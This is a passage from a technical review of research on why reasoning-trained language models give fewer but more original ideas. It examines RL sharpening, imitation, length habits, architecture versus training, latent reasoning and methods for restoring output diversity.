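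They also derived why entropy falls. Reinforcing an answer that is already probable concentrates the distribution, while reinforcing a rare success spreads it out. Since successful answers tend to be ones that were already probable, the first effect is usually stronger. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the changes in entropy closely followed this prediction, and the concentrating effect was strongest on easy questions.

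Accuracy and token entropy both change steadily during training, so the good fit between them does not prove that a model must give up variety to become accurate. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and data. Token entropy is also an imperfect measure of variety in answers, since the two moved in opposite directions in ProRL.

Low entropy could also affect the reasoning text. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that self-checking, error correction and rare solutions tend to occur where token entropy is high. A sharpened model might therefore draft fewer alternatives, but this correlation alone cannot establish that it does.

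#### Where sharpening fits the findings

Sharpening agrees well with the experiments on mathematics and programming, in which RLVR raised accuracy but lost more solvable questions than it gained. Wu and colleagues add further support using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. They measured the perplexity of solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 under both ProRL and its starting model. Perplexity was higher under ProRL on AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model had solved (2.12 versus 1.70), and lower on OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL had solved (1.38 versus 1.65). Training seems to have made whole approaches to a problem more or less accessible, even when another model wrote the solutions.

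The explanation works less well for the Olmo 3 Think model, which lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning began and then regained a little. It is also unclear whether the explanation applies to brainstorming, since no program can check uses for a plastic bottle. For it to apply, training on mathematics would have to narrow answers to unrelated questions as well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model's entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others, which suggests that any such spillover is weaker than the direct effect.

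### Imitating a few teachers

Imitation has a different optimum. If q(y) is the share of training examples that give response y, supervised fine-tuning minimises

loss = −Σ q(y) log π(y)

The loss is smallest when π equals q, so a model that reaches the minimum reproduces the distribution of its training examples. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes this as minimising KL in the forward direction, from the data to the model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead minimises it in the reverse direction, from the model to the reward-adjusted reference.

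The difference matters for rare answers. In the same question, the two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If every example contains the common answer, the ideal student always gives it and drops the other. If the examples contain each answer equally often, the ideal student gives each half the time. Reinforcement learning with equal rewards would not produce that even split at its optimum. The loss also becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to a response in the data, so imitation keeps the student from dropping answers that the teachers show, but not those they leave out.

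This explanation predicts that the variety of a student model's outputs depends more on the examples than on the method. The Countdown experiment by Zhou and Li fits this prediction well, because the model found more of the valid solutions as the number of examples per problem increased. The large loss of variety in Olmo 3 Think, which imitated only two teachers, also fits. But the Instruct model learned from more teachers and ended up about as uniform after its preference training, so models can also lose variety for other reasons.

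Imitation does not always narrow what a model can do. A model that imitated DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts. Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning preserved coverage better than reinforcement learning did.

These results could be consistent if the outcome depends on what the base model could already do. On hard mathematics problems, a teacher supplies solutions that the student rarely or never found. On stories and summaries, the base model already produces many acceptable answers, and a teacher with a consistent style replaces them with a smaller set. A proper test would vary only the number of teachers and measure the results on both kinds of task.

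This account easily explains the better quality, since developers choose strong teacher models. A student model would also copy the length of its teachers' lists, so a teacher that tends to give short answers could pass on both a narrow range of ideas and a tendency to list few of them.

### Habits of length and format

A model may list few ideas simply because its training favoured short answers. Developers reward many things besides correctness. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe rewards for following a required format and identify length bias, where an answer's length itself affects its reward, as a recurring flaw.

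The scoring rule alone can determine how long a list should be. Suppose a model has four candidate answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 of being correct, and no other correct answers exist. The expected number of correct answers is therefore 2.2. The table shows approximate scores, calculated from expected counts, for a model that lists its most probable candidates first.

| Items listed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
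|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Training for precision would teach this model to list one item, training for F1 three, and training for recall all four, even though its knowledge is the same in each case. RLVR on mathematics usually rewards a single final answer, so it might also encourage a model to commit to one candidate on other questions, though this is speculation.

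If habits determine length, list lengths should vary more between developers than between reasoning and non-reasoning models, and small changes to the prompt should alter them. The brainstorming results match both predictions, since two OpenAI models wrote by far the longest lists and the persona prompt shortened every model's list. Haase and colleagues attribute the number of ideas largely to a model's decoding (how it generates text) and alignment (the training that shapes its behaviour).

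Their prompt banning titles and colons shows that format can also affect content. Under this prompt, 99.99% of ideas contained no colon. Without their usual layouts, the models converged on the same phrases and produced over 100 exact copies of common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse. The share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points compared with the baseline.

Experiments that switch thinking on and off do not rule out learned habits as an explanation, because a model can learn a different habit for each mode. The emotion-labelling model that Han and colleagues studied may have done so.

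Habits do not readily explain why the items get better. Shortening a list raises its average quality only if the missing items would have been worse than average. That could happen if a model lists its best ideas first. Good ideas similarly became less frequent late in the human sessions that Reinig and Briggs studied. But leaving out weaker items cannot explain why Claude's shorter Spelling Bee lists contained more correct words.

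Asking both modes for the same number of ideas would help show whether the quality gap comes from habits of length or from drafting. If the two modes differ only in how long their answers usually are, the gap should mostly disappear once both list ten ideas. If the thinking mode drafts thirty ideas and reports the best ten, its advantage should remain. When Haase, Hanel and Pokutta set a target of 100 uses per object, the reasoning model o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o. This counts slightly against drafting, but the two models differ in many other ways, and a target of 100 leaves a model few ideas to discard.

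## Architecture, training, prompt or setting: what the effect depends on

Haase and colleagues write that their reasoning effect "appears specific to models architecturally designed for reasoning". Taken literally, this means that the effect depends on the structure of the network, and that training an ordinary network to reason would not produce it.

A model's architecture is the structure of its network, meaning how many layers of calculation it has, how wide the layers are and how they connect. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights. Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently because their weights differ. A run-time setting, such as thinking mode or temperature, changes how the software runs a finished model, while a prompt changes only the text the model receives.

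Haase and colleagues use "architecture" more loosely. They call Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 235B Thinking "reasoning-oriented architectures" and the two GPT models "high-fluency architectures", but these labels reflect how many ideas the models produced and how original those ideas were, not how the networks are built. They list the size of six of the 12 models only as "Large". In their limitations section, they acknowledge that they cannot attribute differences between models to architecture alone.

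### The Qwen models share one architecture

Qwen publishes the structure of its models, so readers can check the claim for the Qwen pair. The table combines data from Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the original model, and Qwen's pages for the two models that replaced it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that draw information from other tokens. Experts are blocks within a layer, and the network uses only a few of them for each token.

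| | Original Qwen3 235B | Later non-thinking model | Later thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (used per token) | 235 billion (22 billion) | 235 billion (22 billion) | 235 billion (22 billion) |
| Layers | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Attention heads (query / key-value) | 64 / 4 | 64 / 4 | 64 / 4 |
| Experts (used per token) | 128 (8) | 128 (8) | 128 (8) |
| Longest text, in tokens | 128K | 262,144 | 262,144 |
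| Modes | Both | Non-thinking only | Thinking only |

All three releases that Haase and colleagues may have run have the same layers, heads and experts, so architecture cannot explain why the thinking version listed 38% fewer ideas and scored slightly higher on originality. The original model has a lower limit on text length, but that limit is still far above the length of these lists.

The differences come from training and settings. Qwen Team trained the original model in four stages after pretraining: imitation of long reasoning texts, reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. The third stage enabled the same weights to answer with or without reasoning. Alibaba, Qwen's parent company, later dropped this approach and trained reasoning and non-reasoning models separately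 to improve quality, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*.

Qwen's test results show how much training can change within one architecture.

| Test | Original, thinking off | Original, thinking on | Later non-thinking model | Later thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24.7 | 81.5 | 70.3 | 92.3 |
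| Creative Writing v3 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| WritingBench | 77.0 | 80.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 |

After the new training, the AIME score without a separate reasoning block rose from 24.7 to 70.3. On Creative Writing, thinking added 4.2 points in the original model, but the later non-thinking model scored 1.4 points higher than the later thinking one. A change in training can therefore remove the advantage of thinking on a creative task, though on WritingBench the advantage stayed at about 3 points. Neither writing benchmark measures how many ideas a model produces.

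Recommended sampling settings also differ. Qwen advises a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 for the later non-thinking model, and a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for the thinking model. The lower temperature makes the thinking model less random, but the higher top-p keeps more of the unlikely tokens, so the combined effect on its ideas is hard to predict.

Reasoning models also have very different architectures. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen reasoning models with and without mixture-of-experts layers, and one with a different attention design. In Tuck and Verma's Spelling Bee experiment, thinking lengthened the word lists of the Qwen3 30B model, which has experts, and of the four Qwen3 models without them, so the direction of the effect did not depend on whether a model had experts.

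### The chain-of-thought prompt

Haase and colleagues prompted every model to think step by step, but this did not raise originality. They concluded that the effect depends on architecture, specifically on a model being designed for reasoning, rather than on reasoning of any kind.

Average originality went from 3.49 with the baseline prompt to 3.46, and the average number of ideas rose from 57.6 to 61.3. The table shows the models with the most informative changes.

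| Model | Ideas, baseline → step by step | Originality, baseline → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 → 76.3 | 3.50 → 3.57 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 | 22.0 → 33.4 | 3.38 → 3.44 |
| Grok 4.1 | 21.9 → 29.9 | 3.52 → 3.30 |
| GPT 5.2 | 176.6 → 139.9 | 3.50 → 3.42 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 66.5 → 51.3 | 3.39 → 3.43 |
| Qwen 3 235B Thinking | 30.9 → 32.0 | 3.48 → 3.53 |
| All 12 models | 57.6 → 61.3 | 3.49 → 3.46 |

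Ten of the 12 models listed more ideas, while GPT 5.2 and the non-thinking Qwen model listed fewer. Claude's list grew by 70% and its originality rose slightly, which does not fit the "fewer but better" pattern.

The prompt made almost no difference to originality. The average change was −0.02 for the seven models that probably answered without a reasoning block and +0.01 for the four that reason by default. Grok 4.1 is left out because its setting is unclear. If the prompt could stand in for a thinking mode, it should have helped most in the models that would not otherwise reason.

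This result is weak evidence about reasoning because the prompt also suggests where to look for uses. Besides the questions about the bottle's features and how to modify it, the prompt includes questions about what the features could be used for and where the bottle might be useful, with emergencies, education, science, art and play as suggestions. A model can go through these one by one and add a few ideas for each, which would explain the longer lists. Starting from the bottle's shape and volume may also lead to practical uses instead of surprising ones.

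The prompt that suggests fields to draw on supports this reading. It too mentions art and education, but it also tells the model to be bold and weird and to push for the unexpected, and it raised originality. The wording of the guidance therefore matters a great deal, and a bare instruction to think step by step might have had a different effect from the instruction Haase and colleagues tested.

The required JSON format is another problem, because a model that has no separate reasoning block gets little room to write the steps. Such a model could still write some reasoning before the JSON, but Haase and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Maekawa and colleagues avoided the problem in their rare-features experiment by giving the explanation its own field in the answer.

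Even if a well-designed prompt failed, that would not be evidence that the effect depends on architecture, because reasoning models also differ from other models in their training and settings. "Designed for reasoning" more likely means that developers trained a model to write reasoning and then ran it with thinking turned on.

### What each comparison can isolate

A comparison can isolate a cause only if everything else stays the same.

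| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What a difference can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with thinking on and off | Architecture and weights | Reasoning text, and sometimes sampling settings | The effect of reasoning before the answer | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Spelling Bee |
| One architecture with different training | Network structure | Weights, and often settings | The effect of training, combined with any change in settings | The later Qwen models; the Olmo 3 routes |
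| One model with different prompts | Architecture, weights and settings | Instructions | The effect of that wording | The step-by-step prompt |
| Different architectures with matched training | Data, training method and size | Network structure | The effect of architecture | No example in the brainstorming study |
| Different commercial models | Only the prompt | Potentially everything else | Which product does better on the task | The 12 models in the brainstorming study |

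The first comparison is the cleanest test of reasoning at run time, but the switch depends on training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how the switch works in Qwen3. When a user turns thinking off, the software puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's answer. This block is a short piece of text, much like a prompt, and it has a strong effect because training included many examples of direct answers after such a block.

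Training can also change one mode much more than the other. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one base model in three ways, the mixed training greatly lengthened answers with thinking off. With thinking on, the mixed version performed almost the same as the version trained only on reasoning examples. It scored 86% on MATH500 with answers of 4,539 tokens, compared with 87% and 4,341 tokens for the reasoning-only version.

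The order of training also matters. In another experiment with 20,000 examples, Wang, Yang and colleagues first taught a model to reason and then introduced the mixture. With thinking off, its answers on MATH500 averaged 870 tokens, compared with 2,214 when they mixed the examples from the start. Both versions had the same architecture and switch, so a result from one model's "off" mode may not apply to another's.

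Comparing the later Qwen models includes effects of training that switching thinking on and off would miss, but it cannot separate them from the effect of the reasoning text. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the brainstorming prompts with thinking on and off would also be useful, because Haase and colleagues probably tested it only with thinking off.

### Reasoning in continuous states

Some experimental models reason without writing words, which changes how information moves through the network. In an ordinary model, the last layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The software then chooses a token, and only that token becomes the next input.

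Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips this choice. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) feed the model's hidden state, which they call a continuous thought, straight back in as the next input. After a fixed number of these thoughts, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer. Coconut keeps the layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and changes only the connection between one step and the next, so it is a borderline case of a new architecture.

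Training begins with ordinary reasoning texts and gradually replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts, starting from the first step. The model learns only from its predictions of the text that remains. This training doesn't force a thought to represent one particular step, so in principle a thought could represent several possible steps at once.

#### How many alternatives a thought holds

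Hao and colleagues tested this idea on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with statements such as "every dax is a wug". Solving a puzzle means finding a path from one category to another. To see what a continuous thought contained, they made the model switch to text right after the thought and measured the probability it gave each possible next category.

In one puzzle with four possible first steps, the model gave the most likely one a probability of 0.33 after one thought. After two thoughts, it gave the most likely category a probability of 0.87. Across the test puzzles, the model also spread probability over several candidates after the first thought and over fewer after the second. Hao and colleagues compare this to a breadth-first search, which follows many paths at once.

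Later experiments cast doubt on whether the model needs these alternatives. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with the Coconut method and then removed the continuous thoughts. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer also dominated the models' internal predictions from the first step, which suggests that they found it directly from the question. Hao and colleagues originally also found that a version of Coconut trained without any thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, close to the full version's 97.0%.

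*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) reports that Coconut's thoughts for different inputs became nearly identical after two steps, so they could hold little information about any particular problem.

Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that these models' thoughts favoured the correct next step but still gave considerable probability to other possible steps. Removing the thoughts lowered a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) also found that continuous thoughts in trained models most resembled the points at the edge of the search, where several paths were still open.

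Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then trained four networks on the same puzzles, using a different architecture for each but keeping them all at about 15 million parameters.

| Shape of the network | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 768 numbers per hidden state | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 layers, 544 numbers | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 layers, 384 numbers | 81.6% | 73.2% |
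| 12 layers, 320 numbers | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The wide, shallow networks depended heavily on their thoughts, while the narrow, deep ones hardly used them. Width seems to matter more than depth, because a 12-layer network with 768 numbers per state also relied on its thoughts, scoring 91.2% with them and 34.1% without. Architecture can therefore affect how a model reasons, but these are tiny networks tested on one kind of puzzle, and accuracy does not measure how many alternatives each thought contains.

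#### How many different answers come out

The number of alternatives inside a thought matters to a user only if they reach the output. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this on GSM8K's school word problems with an improved version of Coconut. The model produced 100 solutions per problem, working through the first one to five steps in continuous thoughts and completing the rest in text. A text model wrote the same number of opening steps in words for comparison.

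| Opening steps | Different final answers, Coconut | Different final answers, text | Solved at least once, Coconut | Solved at least once, text | Majority vote correct, Coconut | Majority vote correct, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 82% | 62% | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 76% | 48% | 40% | 43% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 69% | 44% | 39% | 44% |

Coconut gave many more different answers and solved more problems at least once. But each problem has only one correct answer, so nearly all of the 28 different answers were wrong. The extra variety did not help majority voting, which did slightly worse after three or five steps. The number of different answers also fell as more of the reasoning was done in continuous thoughts, whereas a true breadth-first search should have kept adding possibilities.

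The comparison favours Coconut because the text model always wrote the same first five steps for a given problem, which left little to vary. A text model that sampled every step would be a fairer baseline and would probably give more than 1.4 different answers.

The training method affected how many different answers a model gave, even when the network stayed the same. Cui, Dai and colleagues trained GPT-2 with four methods of continuous reasoning and sampled 100 final answers per problem. The model trained with Coconut gave 15.8 different answers on average, while the one trained with CoLaR, which ties each thought closely to the written reasoning, gave 3.2. The researchers conclude that stronger guidance during training allows fewer alternatives. This pattern did not fully hold for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which gave 7.6 different answers with CoLaR and 6.4 with CODI, a method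 with weaker guidance.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, found much less useful variety in Coconut. Coconut and two similar methods, CODI and PCCoT, always produce the same thoughts for a given question, so the researchers added random noise to get different ones and drew 16 samples per problem. The table shows the change compared with a single answer, in percentage points.

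| Method | Solved at least once in 16 samples | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | +4.6 | −1.5 |
| CODI | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| PCCoT | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| FLaRe, first stage | +16.6 | +3.3 |
| FLaRe, second stage | +14.7 | +1.8 |

Ouali and colleagues did not find the large gains that Cui, Dai and colleagues did, probably because the two groups sampled differently. Ouali's group disturbed the thoughts themselves and drew 16 samples, while Cui and Dai's group varied the text after the thoughts and drew 100.

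Ouali and colleagues' method, FLaRe, starts from random noise and refines it into a thought over several steps, so different noise can lead to a different line of reasoning without any added disturbance. In the second stage of training, the model learns from its own thoughts that led to correct answers. This stage improved its accuracy on single answers but slightly reduced the gain from repeated sampling, partly because fewer problems remained unsolved after one attempt.

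### Repeating layers

A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped model, passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The repeated passes add computation without adding reasoning text or parameters. Unlike Coconut, this approach changes the network's architecture.

None of these studies measured alternatives in looped models. Ouali and colleagues include such models in their overview of methods but not in their test of variety, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues leave them for future work. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that, in a model that reasons in hidden states, thoughts that led to correct answers lay closer together than those that led to wrong answers. Less variety among a model's thoughts could therefore partly reflect fewer mistakes, but the result does not show how many correct alternatives the model considers.

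The experiments with continuous thoughts used puzzles and mathematics problems with one correct answer, so they provide no evidence about the length or originality of a list of ideas. Looped models would be good for testing this, because researchers can change how many times the model repeats its layers while keeping the weights and the prompt the same. If more repetitions led to shorter lists of better ideas, written reasoning could not be the cause.

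## Attempts to recover breadth without losing quality

Users can change the prompt, the number of runs and the language of the reasoning, and developers can also change the training. Each change tests the supposed trade-off between breadth and quality. If breadth returns and quality holds, the narrow output was only the model's default behavior, but if quality falls every time breadth rises, the trade-off may be a real limit.

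### Asking for more answers

The simplest change is to ask for more answers in one prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as possible to open-ended requests. This produced a more varied set than asking for one or two answers at a time.

Diversity coverage measures breadth and quality together. It is calculated by collecting 50 answers per request, adding up the quality scores of the distinct ones, and dividing by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. A repeated answer adds nothing to the score, and a poor answer adds little. The table shows results for requests taken from real conversations.

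| Model used | Distinct answers out of 50 | Mean quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best single model overall | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| A random model for each request | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |
| A model chosen by a trained selector | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| The best model for each request, chosen with hindsight | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |

OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest models, scored best of any single model because it gave many different answers, though their quality was low. The last row has nearly as many distinct answers and much higher quality, so breadth and quality can occur together, but no single model achieved both on most requests.

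### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling asks a model for several answers and a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in a paper of the same name because they think preference training rewards familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, people tended to rate a response as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

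If a reward model learns this bias, training raises the reference model's probabilities to the power γ before rescaling them, even among equally good answers:

γ = 1 + α / β

Here α is the strength of the bias and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the two are equal, γ is 2, and an answer that was four times as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. A model asked for one joke then usually returns the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for a distribution of jokes instead returns something close to the range it learned in pretraining.

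In creative writing tests with 30 responses per prompt, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety, measured with embeddings, as separate requests for one answer each. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
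| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for nearly all of the gain. For poems and stories, the request for probabilities mattered more.

Verbalized Sampling also recovered much, but not all, of the variety that training seemed to have removed. In Tulu 3, an open 70B model, the variety of poems requested one at a time fell from 20.8% after SFT to 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30%, compared with 45.4% for the base model.

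Asking for a plain list and using the basic form of Verbalized Sampling lowered quality scores, especially in smaller models. Quality also fell when a prompt asked for too many candidates at once. Two variants of Verbalized Sampling, one with step-by-step reasoning and one spread over several turns, improved quality in larger models. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, Verbalized Sampling covered more of the answers while precision stayed close to 100%.

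#### Compared with more reasoning

The ICML 2026 study *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* found that higher reasoning effort made research ideas more varied. For the models and keyword subsets tested, the Verbalized Sampling prompt at low effort produced ideas at least as varied as the ordinary prompt did at high effort. It used 80–100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea, with no detectable fall in judged quality.

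Part of the saving may come from sharing the reasoning among several ideas. A model that reasons once and then lists five ideas uses 80% fewer reasoning tokens per idea than one that reasons for just as long about each idea.

The two methods' ideas were also distinguishable, since an idea's nearest neighbours in embedding space tended to come from the same method. Using both might therefore help someone who needs wide coverage.

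Another experiment suggests that models can describe a wider range of answers than they give. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people in psychology experiments. On text tasks, the median divergence from the real distribution of human answers was 0.11 when the model stated the distribution itself and 0.29 when researchers built one from ten separate runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a distribution, which probably explains part of the gap.

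### Pooling several runs

Pooling runs helps only if the runs differ. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the similarity of product ideas from GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training. The average similarity of ideas from independent sessions was 0.23 higher than with the plain prompt. A new session does not include the model's earlier ideas, so the model may start with the same ones each time. Compared with the plain prompt, random personas lowered similarity by 0.08 and random constraints by 0.06.

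Changing the source material also helps. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues found that, with reasoning on, ideas based on the same papers were 17–25% less varied than ideas written from the topic alone. Switching papers between runs added variety that repeated runs with the same papers did not. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), choosing the best of several responses also worked better when the prompts varied.

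Pooling different models is less reliable. When Liu and colleagues took half the answers from each of their two best models, diversity coverage rose from 23.8% to 25.6% on one set of requests but fell from 47.0% to 45.6% on another. Letting models work together can also fail. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger models gave better individual ideas but added less and less variety to the group's output.

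### Reasoning in other languages

Users can also vary the reasoning. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) made four open reasoning models think in 15 languages. They started the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language. After the reasoning, they inserted an English phrase so that the final answer would be in English.

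Every model answered each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times, and a classifier grouped answers that were effectively the same. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of distinct answers. GPT-4o mini rated answer quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | English reasoning | Average of other languages | One answer per language | Quality, English → average of other languages |
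|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 96.8 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 96.9 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 97.4 → 95.7 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 95.8 → 93.6 |

Mixing languages raised the number of distinct answers by 33–53%, while quality in the other languages was only 1.0 to 2.2 points lower on average. Xu and Zhang scored quality for each language separately, and a mixture's score should be close to the average of those scores. But nearly all the scores were above 90, so the judge may have missed differences between good and excellent answers.

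Reasoning in some languages lowered quality more than in others. When the DeepSeek model reasoned in Hebrew, its quality fell from 95.8 to 89.2, although it gave more distinct answers. Reasoning in Malay lowered the same model's quality by 1.9 points and did not increase variety.

Mixing languages was not always the best choice. On a second set of questions, the best single language beat the mixture for two of the four models. In a test of cultural values, telling Qwen3 32B to give novel responses produced more variety than mixing languages did (53.4 versus 50.4 on a 100-point scale).

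These gains suggest that the reasoning text affects how much answers vary. Removing it from Olmo 3 left most answers just as uniform, but changing the language of the reasoning made these models' answers more varied.

### Equal numbers of tokens

Most of these methods use extra computation, so a fair test must also count tokens. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven ways of improving mathematics answers, including planning, self-criticism and debate between copies of a model. Mirzaei counted the tokens each method generated and compared the method with simple majority voting that used the same number of tokens.

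The experiment tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 problems from each of two benchmarks. None of the seven methods was reliably better than voting in any of 36 comparisons. In ten comparisons the method was reliably worse, although only two of those differences remained reliable after correction for the number of tests. With the 7B model, two methods that repeatedly revised an answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting.

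Models chose better among their own candidate solutions as size increased. Mirzaei drew eight solutions and either asked the model to pick the best one or took a majority vote. Voting beat the model's own pick by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks in the 1.5B model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points in the 7B model, a difference that could be due to chance. A small model that drafts several answers and discards all but one may therefore reject a good answer.

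Many short attempts therefore beat one long revised answer in these small models. But none of them had reasoning training, which can teach a model to check its work, and each call was limited to 1,024 tokens. *Your Model Diversity, Not Method, Determines Reasoning Strategy* argues that the better choice depends on how widely a model spreads its probability over different approaches. Brainstorming has no equivalent of a majority vote, since the most common idea is often the least original.

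### Separate rewards for precision and recall

Developers can also change the training reward. Han and colleagues designed MER-R1 for emotion labelling, where reasoning had made answers more precise but caused them to omit some correct emotions. The usual F1 reward can contribute to this problem because it does not always weight precision and recall equally.

If a model's average recall is 0.8 and its average precision is 0.4, its F1 is about 0.53. Raising recall by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to F1, while raising precision by 0.1 adds 0.08. A model that lists too many emotions therefore learns mainly to remove some, even if it still misses correct ones.

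The spread of scores also matters, because GRPO compares responses within a group. If the responses differ mostly in precision, F1 will rank them mostly by precision. Let μ be a group's mean and σ its standard deviation, with subscripts for recall (R) and precision (P). Han and colleagues show that, to a close approximation, F1 follows recall more closely when

σ_R / μ_R² > σ_P / μ_P²

and otherwise follows precision at least as closely. MER-R1 removes this imbalance in four steps:

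1. The model writes four responses to a clip, and the software scores each for recall and precision separately.
2. The software calculates a separate GRPO advantage for each measure, which normalises both to the same scale.
3. It adds the two results, so that both measures have equal influence.
4. It adds a smaller reward when reasoning makes a correct emotion more probable, or a wrong one less probable, than in a direct answer.

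The table adds these changes one at a time. Hit rate mainly reflects recall and does not penalise extra labels.

| Training | Basic emotions, hit rate | Basic emotions, F1 | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 reward | 72.4 | 55.9 | 86.1 |
| Separate rewards | 77.5 | 57.2 | 85.9 |
| Separate rewards, each normalised | 82.4 | 58.6 | 85.1 |
| Full MER-R1 | 82.9 | 59.6 | 87.3 |

Recall rose and precision held steady, so the model had been leaving out correct emotions unnecessarily in this task. With the full method, answers given after reasoning also beat direct answers on all five emotion datasets, averaging an F1 of 61.8 versus 60.9.

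Using separate rewards alone slightly lowered the sentiment scores, and only the confidence reward reversed this. The method also needs an extra calculation for each response during training, and it needs a known set of correct labels, which brainstorming lacks.

### Training on different approaches

A model can also learn breadth from its own examples. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tried this on programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved at most twice in 64 attempts:

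1. The model plans several approaches to a problem. In their method, GROOT, it draws a tree of possible decisions and picks different paths through it. In another version, it uses Verbalized Sampling to list approaches with probabilities.
2. The model receives each approach as a hidden instruction and writes a solution as if it had thought of the approach itself.
3. The researchers discard solutions that mention the instruction and those that fail the tests.
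4. They fine-tune the model on the remaining solutions. At test time, it receives only the ordinary prompt.

With four attempts per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the 1,833 training problems, while ordinary sampling solved 42. The next table shows how the fine-tuned models did on two other benchmarks, first on rarely solved problems and then on the full sets.

| Training examples | Rarely solved, pass@1 | Rarely solved, pass@64 | All problems, pass@1 | All problems, pass@64 |
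|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.2 | 21.8 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary samples | 0.2 | 5.2 | 21.4 | 34.2 |
| GROOT | 1.4 | 15.5 | 20.6 | 40.9 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 1.8 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 42.0 |

On the full sets, pass@64 rose by about 7 points and pass@1 fell by about 1. This small trade-off did not appear in a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, where both methods improved pass@1 as well.

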